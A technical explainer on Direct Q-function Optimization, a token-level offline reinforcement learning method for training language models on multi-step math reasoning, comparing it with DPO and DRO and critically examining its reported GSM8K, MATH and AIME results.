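# Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO): training language models to reason with token-level values

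## Training on whole answers and training on each token

Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) is a method for training language models to solve problems that take several steps of reasoning, chiefly in mathematics. Liu, Ji and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, an October 2024 preprint from ByteDance and the University of California, Los Angeles. The two lead authors contributed equally, and the February 2025 revision lists Ji first.

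DQO addresses a difficulty that comes from how people mark mathematics. A written solution may run to hundreds of tokens, the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model produces one at a time. A checker compares the final answer with the known one and marks the whole solution right or wrong. A wrong solution may contain eight correct lines and one mistake, and the mark does not show where the mistake is. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call this the credit assignment problem.

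Liu and colleagues argue that two earlier methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), suit long solutions poorly because both treat a whole solution as a single action. DQO instead treats each token as an action. All three methods follow from one equation, so we can check what this change improves.

### A short answer as a series of decisions

Suppose the prompt is "A box holds 3 rows of 4 eggs. How many eggs are there?" and the model answers "3 × 4 = 12". If each symbol is one token, the response has six tokens, including the marker that ends it. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model in training. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The reward is 1 if the answer is 12 and 0 otherwise. DQO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of stored responses. Online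 methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) sample new responses throughout training, which takes more computation.

A token-level Markov decision process (MDP) describes writing this answer as a series of choices. Each state $s_h$ is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each action $a_h$ is the next token, which is added to the prefix to form the new state. The reward is 0 for every token before the end marker, which receives the checker's mark. The coarser bandit formulation has only one state, the prompt, and one action, the complete response, which receives one reward.

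In the token-level version, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s_h)\big)\Big].$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next token have moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The soft value $V(s)$ of a prefix is the reward that the best policy can expect from there on, less that price. The soft Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity once the next token is fixed, so $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next prefix. (Liu and colleagues add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$ to $Q$, a change of bookkeeping that leaves the best policy the same.) A standard result then gives

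$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms of the first formula yields the identity on which everything else here depends:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

The logarithm on the left is the log-ratio, which measures how much training has raised or lowered the token's probability. The right-hand side is the change in prospects the token causes.

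For example, let $\beta=1$, and suppose that after "3" the reference policy writes "×" or "+" with equal probability, that "×" always leads to 12, and that "+" always leads to 7. The value is $\log\frac{e+1}{2}\approx0.62$ before the choice, 1 after "×", and 0 after "+". The best policy therefore gives "×" a log-ratio of 0.38, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and gives "+" a log-ratio of −0.62, which lowers its probability to 0.27. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of "×" would be above 99.99%. Every other token has a log-ratio of zero, because no other token changes the outcome. Satisfying the identity everywhere therefore solves the credit assignment problem.

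### Three losses from one identity

Add up the identity over all the tokens of a response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the end marker is zero, so only the value of the prompt survives:

$$R=V(s_0)+\beta\sum_h\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)},$$

where $R$ is the total reward. In the example, the right answer gives 1 = 0.62 + 0.38 and the wrong one gives 0 = 0.62 − 0.62.

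DPO, which dates from 2023, compares two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. It assumes that the probability of the preference is $\sigma(R^w-R^l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels in the subtraction. The remaining loss contains nothing but the two models' probabilities:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l|x)}\Big).$$

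Here $x$ is the prompt, and each log-ratio for a full response is the sum of its token log-ratios.

With a single response there is nothing to subtract, and $V(s_0)$ stays in the equation. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, therefore train a second model, a value network $V_\phi$, to estimate it. Their DRO loss squares the gap between the two sides of the summed equation:

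$$L_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\Big(R-V_\phi(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2.$$

Richemond and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$. They show that the value network is essential when training on stored responses, which come from some other policy, because leaving it out biases the update. In ordinary online training, a term of this kind only reduces noise.

DQO starts from the identity before anyone has summed it. At each token, the soft Bellman residual is the amount by which the policy and the value network miss the equality. With $\ell_h$ for the current policy's log-ratio at token $h$, the residual is

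$$\delta_h=\beta\,\ell_h+V_\phi(s_h)-V_\phi(s_{h+1})-r(s_h,a_h).$$

DQO's basic policy loss adds up the squared error at each token, $\sum_h\delta_h^2$. The DRO loss, apart from a factor of one half, adds up the errors first and then squares the total, $(\sum_h\delta_h)^2$. Errors of +0.5 at one token and −0.5 at another therefore cancel in the DRO loss, but both add to DQO's. However, DQO's value network has to give sensible estimates for every prefix, while DRO's only needs to do so for prompts. If the whole response is treated as one action, the two losses coincide, so Liu and colleagues call DRO a special case of their framework. The loss they use in training also includes λ-returns and importance weights.

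### Pairs and single responses

DPO needs a right and a wrong response to the same problem, while DRO and DQO need only single responses with a score. For everyday feedback, the difference is largely in how easy the data is to collect. Richemond and colleagues point out that users give one answer a thumbs-up far more readily than raters compare two.

In mathematics, DPO cannot form a pair from a problem if the sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. Liu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each training problem. On the competition problems of the MATH dataset, Gemma, one of their starting models, answered correctly in 28,295 of 150,000 attempts (19%), so many problems probably had no correct response. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same limit. With only two responses per problem, its DPO model was under-trained, partly because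 many problems yielded no pair, whereas a loss on single responses worked with just one response per problem.

DRO and DQO accept these one-sided sets, but the identity suggests that the policy learns less from them than one would expect from how many there are. If every stored response to a problem is wrong, the best-fitting value for that prompt falls to about 0. Log-ratios of zero then satisfy the equation, so the policy stays at the reference policy. The same happens when every response is correct, except that the value rises to 1. Such sets still train the value network, and they can change the policy while the network's estimate for that prompt is inaccurate.

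### Whether DPO is only a bandit method

Liu and colleagues classify DPO and DRO as bandit methods, in which all tokens of a response are "evenly incentivized or punished". This is accurate for a single DPO update. The DPO loss depends on a sum of log-ratios, so its gradient gives equal weight to every token when it raises the probability of the preferred response's tokens and lowers that of the rejected response's tokens.

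Many such updates together have a less even effect. Take the pair "3 × 4 = 12" and "3 + 4 = 7". The opening "3" follows the same prefix in both responses, so its two terms cancel and the pair gives no training signal for it. The first tokens to get a signal are "×" and "+", as they should be. But the update also raises the probability of "4" in one response and lowers it in the other, although the "4" isn't what made one response better. Other pairs in the data may or may not correct this.

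*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) starts from the token-level MDP, derives the summed equation above, and arrives at exactly the usual DPO loss. It also reinterprets as Q-values the model's logits, which are the raw scores that a language model assigns to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion has the same form as the formula for $\pi^*$, so any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some token-level reward, and DPO adjusts which reward that is. Adding the same constant to all the logits at a prefix changes the Q-values but not the probabilities, so the probabilities don't determine that constant. DQO estimates it with its value network, while DPO never needs it.

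Rafailov and colleagues use a worked example as evidence that DPO assigns credit in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and added two errors, a salary of 250k and a "management position". The log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers call the result encouraging and ask for larger studies.

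A later paper, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), tested whether models could tell which of two responses was better from only half of each. Models trained with a DPO-style loss were right 74% to 80% of the time, compared with 48% to 60% for ordinary reward models, which learn to score only finished responses. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 43.2. A model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.3, but it was nine times larger, with 72 billion parameters. The DPO-trained model scored 72.1 on grade-school problems but only 28.0 on olympiad problems, where locating errors in long solutions matters most.

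Yuan and colleagues give a reason to expect some such ability from any model of this type. They prove that the sum of log-ratios up to a given token is an exact soft Q-value, whatever loss was used to train the model. However, the reward in that theorem is the one the model itself implies, so how well it tracks correctness has to be tested. In their experiments, a DPO-trained model chose well among other models' solutions to MATH problems, averaging 50.4% accuracy against 47.8% for a rival trained on automatically generated step labels. But when the DPO model solved problems itself, its accuracy was 25.8%, down from 45.2% before training. Recognizing where solutions go wrong is evidently a separate skill from writing better ones, which matters for DQO too.

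There is also evidence that DPO divides credit among tokens imprecisely. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token log-ratios through DPO training and found that the tokens with the largest values early on often did not have the largest values at the end. They cite earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks received too much weight. When they reweighted the tokens during training, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 40.8% to 50.6%, but its score on MT-Bench, another such test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) attributes the problem to the labels. It argues that the token-level theory is sound, but that one preference per pair of responses gives little evidence about thousands of tokens.

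DPO can also be interpreted at the token level, so the label "bandit" does not distinguish it from DQO. The methods differ in the data they can use and in whether they measure the error over a pair of responses, over one response or at each token.

### Rewards for parts of a solution

Whether the error is measured over the whole answer or at each token matters most when parts of a solution have their own scores. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while process rewards score intermediate parts. For example, two failed four-line solutions might have line scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1. Both total 2. DRO's loss includes only the total, so it doesn't distinguish between the two solutions and gives every token in each the same weight. DQO's loss includes each score at the token where it occurs.

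Liu and colleagues consider this a central advantage of the token-level formulation. It helps learning but does not change the optimal policy. The per-token KL penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response, so the optimal policy in either formulation is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, which depends on the total reward but not on its position in the response. With unlimited data, a loss on the sum would lead to the same policy. With 20 responses per problem, using the position of a reward may make it much easier to learn which tokens mattered.

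DQO treats each token as an action, and its loss does not divide reasoning into lines or steps, so Liu and colleagues' description of it as "step-wise learning" can mislead. Step-DPO, by contrast, compares whole steps. DQO uses steps only outside the loss, to make process rewards and to inspect the value network after training. To make the process rewards, Liu and colleagues cut failed solutions into segments and had the model continue from each cut 20 times, to find how far into a solution it could still reach a correct answer. To inspect the value network, they read its estimates at the line breaks in a solution to one grade-school problem about baseball cards. The estimate fell from 0.80 to 0.10 across the line with the first false equation. Two segments later it was back at 0.47, although the solution had not recovered.

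## The DQO loss and its two corrections

DQO's loss comes from soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues tested on simulated robots in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Liu and colleagues adapted it to a language model by removing one of its three networks. They then made two corrections, one to how far ahead the training targets extend and one to the weight of each stored response.

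### From three networks to two

Soft actor-critic trains a policy, a Q-network and a value network side by side, on a store of past experience. Each has its own loss:

- The Q-network learns to predict $r(s,a)+V(s')$, the reward plus the value of the next state.
- The value network learns to predict the average of $Q(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a|s)$ over actions that the current policy would take.
- The policy moves towards the distribution proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$.

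In text generation, a Q-network would have to score every token in the vocabulary at every prefix, and the language model already does that. Liu and colleagues therefore define the Q-value through the policy:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)+V_\phi(s).$$

(The paper's version of $Q$ includes the term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$.) With this definition, $e^{(Q_\theta-V_\phi)/\beta}$ equals $\pi_\theta$ exactly, whatever the two networks' weights. The policy already has the form that the third loss would push it towards, so that loss is unnecessary. Training the Q-function also trains the language model, which is why the method is called "direct".

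Substituting the definition into the Q-network's loss gives the policy loss. The target is now $r(s_h,a_h)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)+V_\phi(s_{h+1})$, and the difference between prediction and target is the soft Bellman residual $\delta_h$.

If we put the new $Q_\theta$ into soft actor-critic's value loss, the target becomes $V_\phi(s)$ itself, so the network has nothing to learn. Liu and colleagues instead replace $Q$ with the reward plus the next prefix's value. The loss still needs an average over the current policy's actions. If we estimate that average from the one stored token, whose log-ratio is $\ell_h$, the target is $r(s_h,a_h)-\beta\,\ell_h+V_\phi(s_{h+1})$. This again differs from $V_\phi(s_h)$ by $\delta_h$, apart from the sign, so both networks are trained to reduce the same squared residual. Updating $\theta$ changes the token's probability, and updating $\phi$ changes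 the prefix's estimated value.

Before this shared loss was applied to language models, *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) trained a policy and a value network on one squared error in the same way. The method, called Path Consistency Learning, sums the residuals over $d$ consecutive actions before squaring. With $d=1$, this is DQO's basic loss, except with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. With $d$ equal to the length of the whole response, it is DRO's loss.

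Nachum and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy and value function satisfy the equation on every path, however it was produced, which makes stored data usable. Conversely, any policy and value function that satisfy the equation for every state and action must be the optimal ones.

### Targets that look further ahead

Under the basic loss, the target for each token depends on the value network's estimate one token later. The checker's score enters only at the end marker. Early in training, the estimates elsewhere are poor, and their errors carry over into the targets for the preceding tokens. Liu and colleagues give the resulting bias in these one-step targets as their reason for the first correction.

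They replace the next prefix's value with a λ-return, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, had analysed in a closely related form. The $n$-step return follows the stored response for $n$ tokens and then relies on the value network:

$$G^{(n)}(s_h)=V_\phi(s_{h+n})+\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\big(r_{h+l}-\beta\,\ell_{h+l}\big).$$

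With $T$ tokens left in the response, the λ-return is the weighted average

$$G^{\lambda}(s_h)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-1}\lambda^{n-1}G^{(n)}(s_h)+\lambda^{T-1}G^{(T)}(s_h).$$

At $\lambda=0$ only the one-step return remains. At $\lambda=1$ only the last term does, which contains the observed outcome and no value estimate. The two losses become

$$L_V=\big(G^\lambda(s_h)-V_\phi(s_h)\big)^2,\qquad L_\pi=\big(\beta\,\ell_h+V_\phi(s_h)-r_h-G^\lambda(s_{h+1})\big)^2,$$

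added up over the tokens. Liu and colleagues compute $G^\lambda$ from copies of the two networks through which no gradient passes, so training moves the prediction towards the target and never the target towards the prediction. Soft actor-critic has a similar safeguard, but its target network is a slow-moving average of past weights, while DQO's copies carry the current ones.

Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of $\lambda$ as a tradeoff between bias and variance. At $\lambda=1$ the estimate is unbiased even if the value network is poor, but its variance is high because random variation in a response affects the estimate for every token in it. Lowering $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the variance and introduces bias only to the extent that the value network is wrong.

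Liu and colleagues found that $\lambda=1$ worked best and reported one comparison, on Gemma. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 63.91% with $\lambda=1$ and 60.20% with $\lambda=0.95$. (The February 2025 revision raises the $\lambda=1$ figure to 64.51%.) On MATH, accuracy was 24.90% with $\lambda=1$ and 22.60% with $\lambda=0.95$. With sampled answers, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

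Because $\lambda$ applies once per token, a value of 0.95 gives the final reward a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, at a token 100 places earlier. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, identify this decay as one of two reasons PPO fails on long solutions. The comparison is therefore between learning from the outcome and learning mostly from the value network's estimates about twenty tokens ahead.

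There is also some doubt about the $\lambda=0.95$ run, whose targets may have been faulty. The formula that Liu and colleagues print for $\lambda<1$ omits the last term above, so its weights do not add up to 1. Twenty tokens from the end, they add up to 0.64, which would shrink the targets by about a third if the training code omitted the term too. The printed sum also stops one action before the end marker, where the reward is. That must be a slip, because otherwise the method would never learn from the reward when $\lambda=1$.

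Even without such a fault, the comparison changes two things at once, since the same $\lambda$ sets the targets for both the value network and the policy. Yuan, Yue and colleagues separated the two when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, keeping $\lambda=1$ for the value network and varying it for the policy. On AIME, an American competition exam, the model solved 29.4% of problems with a policy $\lambda$ of 1, 41.9% with 0.99 and 41.3% with 0.95. DQO might gain from the same split, but the result may not carry over, because DQO's policy loss is a regression, and Yuan, Yue and colleagues suggest that regression losses tolerate noise better than policy updates like PPO's.

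### Where the blame falls when λ = 1

The choice of $\lambda=1$ also changes which tokens get the blame for a wrong answer. What follows is a calculation from the published loss, not a claim that Liu and colleagues make. With $\lambda=1$ the error inside the policy loss at token $h$ is

$$\beta\,\ell_h+\beta\sum_{j>h}\bar\ell_j+V_\phi(s_h)-R_h,$$

where $R_h$ is the reward still to come and the bar marks log-ratios from the frozen copy. This is DRO's error with the prefix $s_h$ in place of the prompt. The value of the next prefix, $V_\phi(s_{h+1})$, has disappeared. The loss therefore no longer compares the prospects before a token with the prospects after it.

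In the baseball-card problem, for example, Jorge has as many cards as Matias, Matias has six fewer than Carlos, and Carlos has 20. Gemma's response uses $x$ for Jorge's and Matias's card counts and $y$ for Carlos's, writes the false equation $x=y$ in its fifth segment, and ends with the answer 0. The value network's estimates are between 0.60 and 0.80 after the first four segments and 0.10 after the fifth. If we treat each segment as one action, set all log-ratios to zero (their value at the start of training), and set the final reward to 0, we can calculate the target for $\beta$ times each segment's log-ratio.

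One-step targets are the changes in value. They are within 0.13 of zero for segments 2 to 4 and −0.70 for segment 5, the false equation, so the error stands out. With $\lambda=1$, the target is the final reward minus the value before the segment. Segments 2 to 5 then all get targets between −0.60 and −0.80, so the three correct segments are penalized nearly as much as the false equation. DRO would penalize every segment equally, but here the sixth segment's target is only −0.10 because it starts from a value of 0.10.

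Liu and colleagues present the value estimates in this example as evidence that DQO, unlike DPO and DRO, can find the correct steps in an incorrect response. The value network does find them here, but in the setting that performed best, the policy has to learn from averages over many responses rather than from the drop at segment 5. Some responses that continue from a correct prefix succeed, and their positive targets offset the negative targets of those that fail. With 20 responses per problem, few solutions share more than their opening words, so the model has to do most of this averaging by generalising across similar steps in different solutions. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), a later method that scores only whole responses, comes with a proof that learning can assign credit in this indirect way.

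One-step targets would not have been a safe alternative. In the same response, they would strongly reward the segment that derives the contradiction $0=6$, where the estimate rebounds to 0.47. Another published case is a correct solution to a problem about how many hours Tim slept. The estimate falls from 0.87 to 0.68 across a harmless heading, "Step 2", so one-step training would penalise the heading by 0.19. With $\lambda=1$, the heading's target is +0.13 instead. The estimate reaches 1.06 just before the last line, although no response can earn more than 1, so with $\lambda=1$ that line's target is −0.06. Errors of this size in the value network are a good reason to prefer the noisy outcome to one-step targets.

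### Weighting the stored responses

The second correction addresses the mismatch between the stored data and the current policy. Soft actor-critic can take its states from old experience, but its value loss averages over actions newly sampled from the current policy. DQO has only stored tokens generated by the starting model, and these become less typical of the policy as training changes it.

Importance sampling is the standard remedy. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data, then averaging any quantity over the stored responses, each multiplied by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, gives its average under the current policy. In DQO's experiments the reference policy produced the data, so the ratio for a whole response is the exponential of its summed log-ratios. Liu and colleagues cap it:

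$$w=\min\Big(e,\ \prod_h\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)}\Big).$$

DQO multiplies both losses for the response by $w$ and passes no gradient through $w$, so the policy cannot lower its loss simply by making a badly fitting response unlikely.

The cap, about 2.72, stops any response from dominating a batch. The weight has no lower limit, and small changes per token add up quickly. Suppose a response has 500 tokens and an average log-ratio of −0.01, so each token is about 1% less probable than before. The weight is then $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and the response contributes almost nothing to training. With an average of +0.01, the ratio would be about 148 before the cap reduced it to 2.72.

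Liu and colleagues trained Gemma with the weights on both losses, on either one, and on neither. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Weights on | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 58.68 | 60.20 | 21.96 | 22.68 |
| Value loss only | 56.03 | 56.48 | 20.82 | 20.94 |
| Policy loss only | 63.53 | 64.06 | 22.28 | 23.18 |
| Both losses | 63.91 | 64.06 | 24.90 | 24.68 |

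In the revision, the full method again scores 64.51% on GSM8K. Nearly all the gain there comes from weighting the policy loss. Also weighting the value loss adds at most one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error on a test of 1,319 problems. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, weighting the policy loss alone adds little, and weighting both adds about three points. Weighting only the value loss lowers every score. The ablation results don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are not very reliable.

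### Why weights help when the exact optimum does not need them

Richemond and colleagues had avoided importance sampling because its ratios vary so widely, and their Theorem 1 suggests that it is unnecessary. They prove that the optimal policy and value function minimise the DRO loss, and that no other pair does if the stored data can include every response that the reference policy can produce. The loss is an average of squares, and the optimal pair makes every square zero. Any other pair with zero loss must satisfy the same equation for every response. Since the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, this fixes the value of each prompt, and therefore the policy.

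Positive weights don't affect that argument because, if every square can be zero at once, the weighted loss is still minimized only when they all are. The converse that Nachum and colleagues proved supports the same argument for DQO's token-level equation. Yet weighting improved Gemma's GSM8K score by about five points, so some condition of the theorem must fail in practice.

Coverage fails first, because 20 responses are a tiny fraction of what a model could write and their probabilities add up to almost zero. The condition that all probabilities sum to 1 therefore barely constrains them. For almost any value $c$ of the prompt, the DRO loss on those 20 responses is zero if each stored response's summed log-ratio equals $(R-c)/\beta$, since the probabilities of the unsampled responses can adjust to keep the total at 1. Many policies therefore fit the data perfectly, and the course of training,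 which the weights alter, determines which of them the model ends up near.

The weights change the loss most for wrong answers. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers to a problem are right, and that $\beta=0.03$, the value Liu and colleagues chose. The optimal policy doubles the probability of each right answer, a summed log-ratio of 0.69. For each wrong answer the summed log-ratio is about −33, which divides its probability by more than $10^{14}$. Without weights, the loss keeps lowering the probability of wrong answers long after the policy has stopped writing them, and this may also make similar correct text less likely. The weights nearly stop this, because a wrong answer whose log-ratio has reached −5 has less than 1% of its original weight. This would explain why the weights help the policy loss most, though Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

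Imperfect networks are another departure from the theorem. When no setting of the weights inside the networks makes all the residuals zero, training has to leave errors somewhere, and importance weights concentrate accuracy on responses that the current policy is likely to write. Richemond and colleagues put a bound on the damage from a poor value estimate. If $V$ is held fixed while the policy trains to convergence, the error in the log-probability of a response is at most

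$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_y\Big|\big(V^{\pi}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\Big)\Big|,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value that would fit the policy best. The second factor is zero when the data comes from the policy itself, so a value error then does no harm. Otherwise a small $\beta$ magnifies it. With $\beta=0.03$, a value error of 0.05 and a second factor of 1, the bound allows a log-probability to be wrong by 3.3, a factor of about 28. Importance weighting makes the stored data behave more like the policy's own, within the limits of the cap.

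Freezing the targets also matters. DQO trains each network toward a target computed from the other's current state, whereas Path Consistency Learning minimizes a single joint loss. Without importance weights, the value network learns the average outcome of the stored responses. With them, it learns something closer to the current policy's expected outcome. If only the value loss has weights, the policy loss compares old responses with the expected outcome of a newer and usually better policy. Most of the old responses then fall below the value estimates, so training lowers their probabilities, which plausibly explains why this combination did worst.

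The weights also complicate the comparison with DRO, which has none. On Gemma with greedy decoding, DRO scored 60.58% on GSM8K (62.92% in the revision) and 24.56% on MATH, both higher than DQO without weights. Moving from whole responses to tokens was therefore not enough to beat DRO on this model. Liu and colleagues do not report results for DRO with the same weights, which would separate the benefit of weighting from that of a token-level loss.

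## Results on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024

Liu and colleagues compared DQO with five other offline methods on three starting models. Two of these, Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, are general-purpose models that were trained on the GSM8K (7,473 problems) and MATH (7,500 problems) training sets. The starting model generated 20 responses to each problem, sampling each token from at most the 16 most probable. A script then extracted and graded the final answers.

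The third model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is specialised for mathematics. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 4,096 long solutions, then trained it on problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They tested it on MATH and on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

The simplest baseline is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the dataset's solutions. Rejection sampling trains it to imitate its own correct responses. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and DRO both learn from single responses marked good or bad, but KTO has no value network. The remaining baseline is DPO. Liu and colleagues report no results for PPO, step-level DPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method that compares several fresh responses to the same prompt. Part of their case for DQO is that online methods need more compute, but their experiments don't measure how much accuracy,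 if any, an offline method gives up.

DPO had less data than DRO and DQO because Liu and colleagues limited it to 12 randomly chosen pairs per problem. Even a problem with one right and 19 wrong responses offers 19 possible pairs, so every problem with both right and wrong responses supplied exactly 12. Dividing the size of each DPO dataset in the paper's first version by 12 therefore gives the number of problems DPO could use. For Qwen2, this was 98% of the GSM8K problems and 73% of the MATH problems. For Gemma, it was 78% and 39%.

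### Scores in the February 2025 revision

The table gives accuracy in percent. The GSM8K and MATH scores are for greedy decoding.

| Starting model and test | Before training | Best other method | DQO | DQO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 39.65 | 63.46 (DPO) | 64.51 | 1.05 |
| Gemma, MATH | 17.04 | 24.56 (DRO) | 24.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 58.56 | 71.40 (rejection sampling) | 74.22 | 2.82 |
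| Qwen2.5, AIME 2024 | 14.33 | 23.11 (rejection sampling) | 25.33 | 2.22 |

DPO scored 23.18% on MATH with Gemma and 68.16% with Qwen2.5. DQO does not always beat DPO, which scored higher on GSM8K when Qwen2 sampled its answers (85.67% against 85.13%).

DQO's advantage over DPO is larger where DPO had to discard more problems. With Gemma, DQO leads by 1.72 points on MATH and 1.05 on GSM8K. With Qwen2, it trails on GSM8K, where DPO could use nearly every problem. This pattern is consistent with DQO learning from the problems DPO discarded, but the differences are small enough that it could be due to chance.

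These tests have since become too easy for larger models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) notes that GPT-4 reached 97.1% on GSM8K with a special prompt, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places leading models at or near the human baseline on AIME.

Some of the test problems may also have been in the starting models' pretraining data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents strong evidence of this for GSM8K and MATH in four small models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which are related to the models DQO used. Memorised problems would raise the scores of every method in a comparison, since all start from the same model, and would leave fewer problems on which a better method could show an advantage.

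### What changed between the two versions

The revision has stronger baselines than the October 2024 version. The greedy scores for Gemma show the difference most clearly:

| Test and version | DPO | DRO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, October 2024 | 57.85 | 60.58 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, February 2025 | 63.46 | 62.92 | 64.51 |
| MATH, October 2024 | 22.62 | 24.56 | 24.90 |
| MATH, February 2025 | 23.18 | 24.56 | 24.90 |

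On GSM8K, DQO's lead over DPO fell from 6.06 points in the first version of the experiment to 1.05 in the revised version, and its lead over DRO fell from 3.33 to 1.59. DPO also overtook DRO. The DPO score changed by 5.61 points, more than five times DQO's remaining lead over it. The revised scores no longer support the conclusion that DQO clearly beats DPO on grade-school problems.

Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K before any training rose too, from 59.06% to 76.19%. Alibaba had already released the model's weights, so the difference must come from how Liu and colleagues ran or marked the test. The answer format may be one cause. On GSM8K, models are prompted to put the final answer after four "#" signs, and the script reads it from there. A model that solves the problem but writes its answer in another form may get no credit. Part of every method's gain over the starting model could therefore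 come from practice with the format. This should affect comparisons between trained models less, because they all had that practice.

The revision's text disagrees with its tables in places. The text gives Qwen2's starting score on GSM8K as 72.77%, while the tables give 76.19%. The text also still reports DQO's 2.28-point lead over DPO on MATH with Gemma from the first version. The tables seem more reliable, so the scores here come from them.

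### Which leads are larger than the noise

An accuracy of $s$ on a test of $n$ problems has a standard error of about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) uses this formula, with a deliberately reduced $n$, to judge whether leading models really differ. With the full number of problems, the standard error for Gemma is about 1.3 points on GSM8K (1,319 problems) and 0.6 on MATH (5,000 problems). If the errors of two methods were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.9 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because both methods answer the same problems.

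By this measure, DQO's leads over DPO and DRO on GSM8K with Gemma are within the noise, as is its lead of 0.34 over DRO on MATH. Its lead of 1.72 over DPO on MATH is about two standard errors, and its lead of 2.82 over rejection sampling with Qwen2.5 is about three.

Variation between training runs is a second source of noise. The deviations that Liu and colleagues report come from resampling answers from the same trained model with new random seeds. Training the model again would give slightly different weights and another score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this directly by repeating one training recipe with only the seed changed, and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance. If that were true of DQO and its baselines, the standard error on a difference in MATH scores would be about 1.5 points. The lead over rejection sampling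 would then be a little under two standard errors, and the lead over DPO with Gemma only a little over one. Other recipes are steadier, such as the method proposed in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), where three training runs differed by only about 0.3 points. Without repeated runs of DQO, we can't tell which case it is closer to.

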